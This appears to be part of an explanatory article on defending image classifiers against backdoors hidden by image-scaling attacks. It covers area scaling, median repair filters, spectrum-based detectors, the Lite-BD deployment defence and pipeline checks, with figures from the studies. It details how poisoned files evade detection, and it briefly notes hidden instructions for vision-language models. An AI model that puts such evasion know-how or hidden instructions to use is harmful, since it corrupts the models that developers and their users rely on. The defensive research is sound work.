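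When the attacker guesses the wrong resizer, the trigger should fade first in source classes with dark backgrounds. In the earlier example, area scaling left a hidden black square only about 12 levels darker than a background of brightness 200. On a background of brightness 40, the difference would be only 2.5 levels. A resizer that only partly weakens the trigger could therefore produce large differences in attack success between classes.

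To check this, a tester would need the ASR for every pair of source and target class under each resizer, and the clean model's rate for the same pictures. GTSRB has 1,806 such pairs, and each target class requires its own backdoored model. Results for small classes would also be noisy, because one extra failure among 20 test pictures lowers the ASR by five points.

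## How can such attacks be prevented or detected?

Developers can change how their software shrinks images to stop triggers that rely on resizing to stay hidden. Finding the altered files in a dataset is harder, especially when the trigger is small. Neither measure removes a backdoor that the model has already learned.

### Resizing that reads every pixel

Area scaling removes the cause of the attack. It gives every pixel in a block equal weight, so an attacker can't control the downscaled image by changing only a few pixels of the original.

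In a 2020 study, Quiring and colleagues tried to defeat area scaling with two attacks designed for it. One spread its changes over all the pixels in a block, and the other rewrote as few pixels as possible. Both produced the hidden image every time, but they largely overwrote the cover image. The second attack still had to change about half the pixels in most pictures and at least 28% in every one. Even when the researchers chose the cover image that most resembled the hidden one, the hidden image was still visible at full size.

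Area scaling takes longer than nearest-neighbour scaling and can blur details that the model needs. It also leaves a faint trace of the hidden content, because the altered pixels still count towards the average. In the team's tests, these traces no longer caused the classifier to predict the attacker's class, but they sometimes caused other mistakes.

A model could in principle learn a backdoor from such traces. At a ratio of 4, the trace of a black square prepared for nearest-neighbour resizing has about 6% of its full strength, probably too faint for a model to learn from. At a ratio of 2, it has 25%, close to the level at which backdoors began to form in Lin and colleagues' tests. None of these studies trained a model on the traces.

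Developers should choose a safer resizing method, such as area scaling, before training. Switching to it only in the deployed product creates another preprocessing mismatch, which can reduce accuracy.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads and not shrinking images at all, and advises against relying on the least vulnerable scaling algorithm. This advice concerns hidden instructions for vision-language models, and some hidden text survives even careful averaging. Many image classifiers can't avoid resizing because they need a fixed input size. An upload limit can still help them, because a lower scaling ratio makes hidden changes easier to see.

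### Repairing the pixels that the resizer reads

Developers who have to keep a vulnerable resizer, for example because their model was built around it, can use a filter that Quiring and colleagues designed to repair images before resizing. The filter finds the pixels that the resizer will read and replaces each one with the median of its neighbours, excluding those that the resizer will also read. The neighbours come from a window around the pixel whose width and height, in pixels, are each twice the scaling ratio.

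The eight-pixel row from the earlier example shows how this works:

200, 200, **0**, 200, 200, 200, **0**, 200

Pillow's nearest-neighbour method reads pixels 2 and 6. When the filter repairs pixel 2, it ignores pixel 6 and takes the median of the remaining neighbours, which all have a brightness of 200. Pixel 2 therefore becomes 200, as does pixel 6 when the filter repairs it, so the small image shows no trace of the trigger. To defeat the filter, an attacker would have to change about half the pixels in each window, which would make the attack visible.

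A faster version copies a random neighbour instead of computing the median. In tests with VGG19 on attack images that successfully hid a whole picture, both filters blocked every attack across seven combinations of library and algorithm. The table shows how often the classifier gave the right output after filtering.

| Filter | Attack images | Unmodified images |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 99.6% to 100% | 98.9% to 99.6% |
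| Random | 88.1% to 97.7% | 89.1% to 98.0% |

These figures use the classifier's five most likely answers, and they probably measure agreement with its answer on the original image rather than with the true label. VGG19's top-five accuracy on clean photographs was 95.70% in the team's later experiment, so 99% agreement with the true labels is unlikely. The results suggest that the median filter lowers clean accuracy only slightly, but they don't measure the drop directly.

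The median filter's running time grows with the square of the scaling ratio. Even so, running either filter took only about a tenth as long as classifying the image with VGG19. The delay would matter more for a tiny network on a phone.

The filter must also match the resizer. If a developer sets up the filter for Pillow and the product later switches to OpenCV, the filter will repair pixels 2 and 6 while the resizer reads pixels 0 and 4, so an attack image made for OpenCV would get through.

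### Why people miss altered files

Prevention can stop an attack without revealing that someone tampered with the data, so a developer who wants to publish a dataset or trace who poisoned it also has to find the altered files.

Looking at the full-size images is an unreliable way to detect these attacks. Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, showed 78 people, mostly students, training images of cats and dogs that each hid a picture of the other animal, and asked them to work out why a classifier performed badly. Most participants suspected the images, but usually for other reasons, such as dogs that looked too much like cats. Five mentioned noise, and only two said someone had tampered with the images.

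Kelly and colleagues then explained the attack and showed the participants seven more pictures, three of them altered. On average, 57.29% of participants flagged each altered picture, but 37.11% flagged each normal one. The researchers had deliberately chosen contrasting pairs of pictures, which leave more visible traces. A small trigger on a well-chosen background would probably be harder to spot.

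### Shrinking an image and enlarging it again

Software can check an image by shrinking it with the developer's resizer, enlarging it again and comparing the result with the original. An ordinary photograph loses some detail but looks much the same, while an attack image turns into an enlarged copy of the hidden picture.

*Decamouflage* combines this test with two others. One replaces each pixel with the darkest value in its neighbourhood, which tends to bring out the hidden picture, and compares the result with the original. The other computes the image's frequency spectrum and counts the bright points in it. The attacker changes pixels at regular intervals, which adds extra bright points. The final decision is a majority vote of the three tests.

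The team set the detection thresholds on one collection of photographs and tested them on another, with 1,000 normal and 1,000 attack images. When they set the thresholds using only normal images, the combined detector missed 0.2% of attack images, according to the results table (the introduction gives 0.3%), and wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal ones. Each individual test took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per image on an ordinary PC. Three commercial recognition services mostly failed to recognise the hidden content in the missed attack images, so those attacks may not have worked anyway.

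These tests covered only attacks that hid a whole picture. The enlarging test flags an image if its mean squared difference from the original exceeds about 1,715, while normal images average 219. Even a trigger that turned 225 pixels from white to black in a 224 by 224 image would add only about 292 to that difference, far too little for the test to flag a typical image.

### Looking for regular traces

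In 2023, Quiring and colleagues improved the frequency test by calculating where the bright points should appear. If the software shrinks a picture from 896 pixels wide to 224, the attacker alters roughly every fourth pixel. This creates a pattern that repeats 224 times across the picture, so bright points should appear in the spectrum at 224 cycles and its multiples. Ordinary photographs can also contain regular patterns, such as a car's radiator grille, but their bright points usually appear elsewhere.

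The team built two detectors on this idea. The "peak spectrum" method checks whether the frequencies around the expected positions are unusually strong compared with the rest of the spectrum. The "peak distance" method finds the strongest point near each expected position and measures how far it is from that position.

The median filter also served as a detector. If repairing the pixels that the resizer reads changes the picture a lot, someone has probably altered those pixels. For small triggers, the detector divided the picture into patches and checked whether one changed much more than the others. One version compared only the sampled pixels in each patch, because the untouched pixels around them would dilute the difference.

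The evaluation used 585 attack images and 585 normal ones for each of seven combinations of library and algorithm. Half the images served to set the thresholds, with a target of 1% false alarms, and the other half to test them. With equal numbers of attack and normal images, a detector that guesses would have an accuracy of 50%. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Method | Whole picture hidden | Small black square hidden |
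|---|---|---|
| Peak spectrum | 99.90% | 89.81% |
| Peak distance | 100% | 80.98% |
| Median repair, whole image | 99.80% | 50.15% |
| Median repair, sampled pixels in patches | 96.54% | 76.38% |
| Shrink and enlarge, mean squared difference | 98.54% | 49.68% |
| *Decamouflage*'s count of spectrum points | 50.00% | 50.00% |

The frequency methods also worked on a picture blended in at only 30% strength, with accuracies of about 99.7%. This matters for clean-label attacks that hide a faint blend, because people are especially likely to miss them.

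Quiring and colleagues found that counting spectrum points gave 50% accuracy with no false alarms, which means that the test flagged nothing. *Decamouflage* reports 98.9% accuracy for the same test. Quiring and colleagues attribute their low accuracy to natural peaks in ordinary photographs, but those would cause false alarms. The reason for the disagreement is therefore unclear.

*Decamouflage* is also inconsistent about how to compare images. It recommends the mean squared difference but rejects peak signal-to-noise ratio as useless, even though the ratio is calculated directly from the mean squared difference and must separate the images equally well. The 2023 team suspects a programming error. Their own result of 98.54% still confirms that the shrink-and-enlarge test works on whole pictures.

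### How many small triggers slip through?

The accuracy figures overstate how well the detectors work on small triggers. The 2023 paper's introduction calls the frequency approach's 90% a detection rate, but accuracy also counts the normal images that the detector correctly leaves alone. The peak-spectrum method had an accuracy of 89.81% and a false-alarm rate of 1.07%, so it found about 81% of the attack images. By the same calculation, the method that compares sampled pixels in patches found only about 54%.

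Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pictures, 1,000 of which contain a small hidden square. The peak-spectrum method would find about 807 of them and wrongly flag about 1,060 normal pictures. Discarding every flagged picture would remove less than 2% of the dataset, but about 193 poisoned pictures would remain, or about 0.2% of the dataset. Some attacks described earlier worked at similar or lower poisoning rates, so discarding the flagged pictures might not prevent a backdoor.

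Combining methods helps somewhat. When an alarm from either the peak-spectrum method or the sampled-pixel method was enough to flag an image, the combination found 86.01% of attack images, with 2.00% false alarms. A majority vote among three methods produced no false alarms in the test, but found only 69.67% of attack images.

The trigger's appearance also affects detection. The peak-spectrum method was 93.03% accurate on a black circle larger than the square and 78.77% accurate on a rainbow-coloured box the size of the square. Setting the threshold with one of these shapes and testing with another barely changed the results, so the developer doesn't need to guess the trigger in advance.

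The best method also depends on the resizer. Comparing sampled pixels in patches was slightly more accurate than the peak-spectrum method for TensorFlow's nearest-neighbour resizing (86.18% against 84.81%), but much less accurate for bicubic resizing (61.95% against 93.52%). A wider kernel, such as bicubic's, forces the attacker to change more pixels, which strengthens the peaks but gives the filter more pixels to repair.

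Attackers who know which detector a developer uses can often make their files harder to detect.

### Disrupting the trigger at deployment

Someone who uses a model through an online service may not have its training data or weights, but can still alter each picture before submitting it, which can disrupt many triggers. In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) compared ten ways to alter a picture and then approximately undo the change, including blurring and sharpening, rotating and rotating back, and JPEG compression. Across five ordinary backdoor attacks, halving the picture's size and enlarging it again reduced the ASR most on average. The comparison used only 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and one network, so it's weak evidence that the ranking would hold elsewhere.

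The Lite-BD defence shrinks the image by a random factor, then enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail to small images. The network was trained on ordinary images, so it tends to restore the object but not the trigger. If the classifier's prediction changes, Lite-BD keeps the new image.

If the answer stays the same after the first stage, Lite-BD removes one band of frequencies at a time and checks whether any removal changes the answer. If none does, Lite-BD treats the picture as clean and returns the original. This second stage is necessary for triggers spread smoothly across the whole picture. Two such attacks on CIFAR-10 still had attack success rates of 95.3% and 94.4% after the first stage alone, but 22.6% and 11.1% after both.

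The main experiments covered ten attacks on each of three datasets. These are the averages for the version with the lowest ASR:

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 7.2% | 93.3% | 88.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.9% | 11.3% | 93.7% | 73.4% |
| GTSRB | 87.6% | 20.0% | 93.3% | 82.6% |

Stopping the attack doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On GTSRB, the classifier correctly identified 68.0% of triggered pictures after treatment, even though the trigger succeeded on only 20.0%.

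Some failures also do not show in the averages. An ordinary pasted patch, the kind of trigger that a resizing attack often hides, still had an ASR of 54.4% on GTSRB, compared with 2.4% on CIFAR-10. Miah and Bi state that Lite-BD had the lowest average ASR on GTSRB, but their table gives a lower figure, 17.3%, for an older defence that shrinks and pads the picture. That defence was useless in practice, however, because it cut clean accuracy to 8.2%.

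Lite-BD loses clean accuracy partly because it treats any changed answer as a sign of a trigger. If shrinking makes the classifier mistake a clean shirt for a coat, Lite-BD keeps the version that caused the mistake.

The same rule could help an attacker whose backdoor responds to blur or resizing. The classifier would identify the original picture correctly and assign the treated one to the target class, and Lite-BD would keep the treated one. None of the ten attacks worked this way, so this is a prediction from the design. The experiments also used small pictures and didn't test triggers hidden by resizing or attackers who planned for the defence.

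Lite-BD took 0.05 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.70 and 6.17 seconds for two defences that use diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise).

### Checking the whole pipeline

The simplest check is to look at training images after preprocessing, when hidden triggers become visible. In the face-recognition example, the reviewer would see Alice in glasses, labeled with the administrator's name. Trail of Bits similarly recommends that finished systems always show users a preview of the image the model receives. The company found that one product, Vertex AI Studio, showed the full-size image instead.

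A developer can't look at millions of pictures, but checking a random sample of the shrunken versions may be enough to discover an attack. If 1% of all the shrunken pictures contain a visible trigger, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of these pictures. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. The reviewer may still fail to recognise a trigger that looks natural. When time is limited, it makes sense to view the shrunken versions of pictures that a detector has flagged.

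The check has to use the actual training settings. If the developer later changes the input size or the resizer, a different hidden picture may appear, so someone has to repeat the check.

Developers should therefore record every setting that affects the model's input:

- the image decoder and any colour conversion
- the resizing library, its version, the algorithm and whether anti-aliasing is on
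- the output size, and whether cropping comes before or after resizing
- the normalisation constants

Version numbers matter because the same line of code can behave differently after an update, as it did in torchvision. A developer can also store a few test images with the exact pixel values that preprocessing should produce, and compare the actual output with those values after every update. Fine patterns such as checkerboards work better than photographs because resizers differ more on fine detail.

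In the final tests, developers should send ordinary files through the exact software that the product will use, because tests inside the training pipeline can miss a mismatch-activated backdoor. It's also worth testing plausible alternatives, such as another resizer, JPEG compression after resizing, or photographs turned sideways. For each one, developers should record the model's accuracy and how often it chooses each class, then compare the results with those of a clean model, as in the four-way test described earlier.

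These tests would expose a backdoor that activates whenever the product compresses its input, because the model would start assigning most of the pictures to one class. They would miss a backdoor that also needs a secret trigger, unless the tester happened to include that trigger.

### What each defence covers

The defences apply at different stages, and a developer who uses only one leaves other attacks open.

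| Defence | Trigger hidden in training files | Visible trigger shown to a backdoored model | Backdoor activated by compression alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe scaling or median repair before training | Prevents the model from learning it | No protection | No protection |
| Scanning training files for resizing traces | Finds many of the files | No protection | No protection |
| Lite-BD at deployment | Does not clean the training data | Often disrupts it | Untested |
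| Viewing preprocessed training images | Can reveal it | Can reveal it if the trigger was in the training data | Unreliable, because the traces are faint |
| Testing through the deployment pipeline | Only if the tester uses the trigger | Only if the tester uses the trigger | Can reveal it |

Safe scaling at deployment blocks triggers hidden in test images, but a visible black square survives scaling and can still activate the backdoor. Reading every pixel also doesn't remove the cause of compression backdoors, because they don't depend on skipped pixels.

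A developer who finds hidden triggers after training can't fix the model by changing the resizer. The most direct remedy is to remove the altered files, switch to safe scaling, and retrain from a version of the model that never trained on those files.
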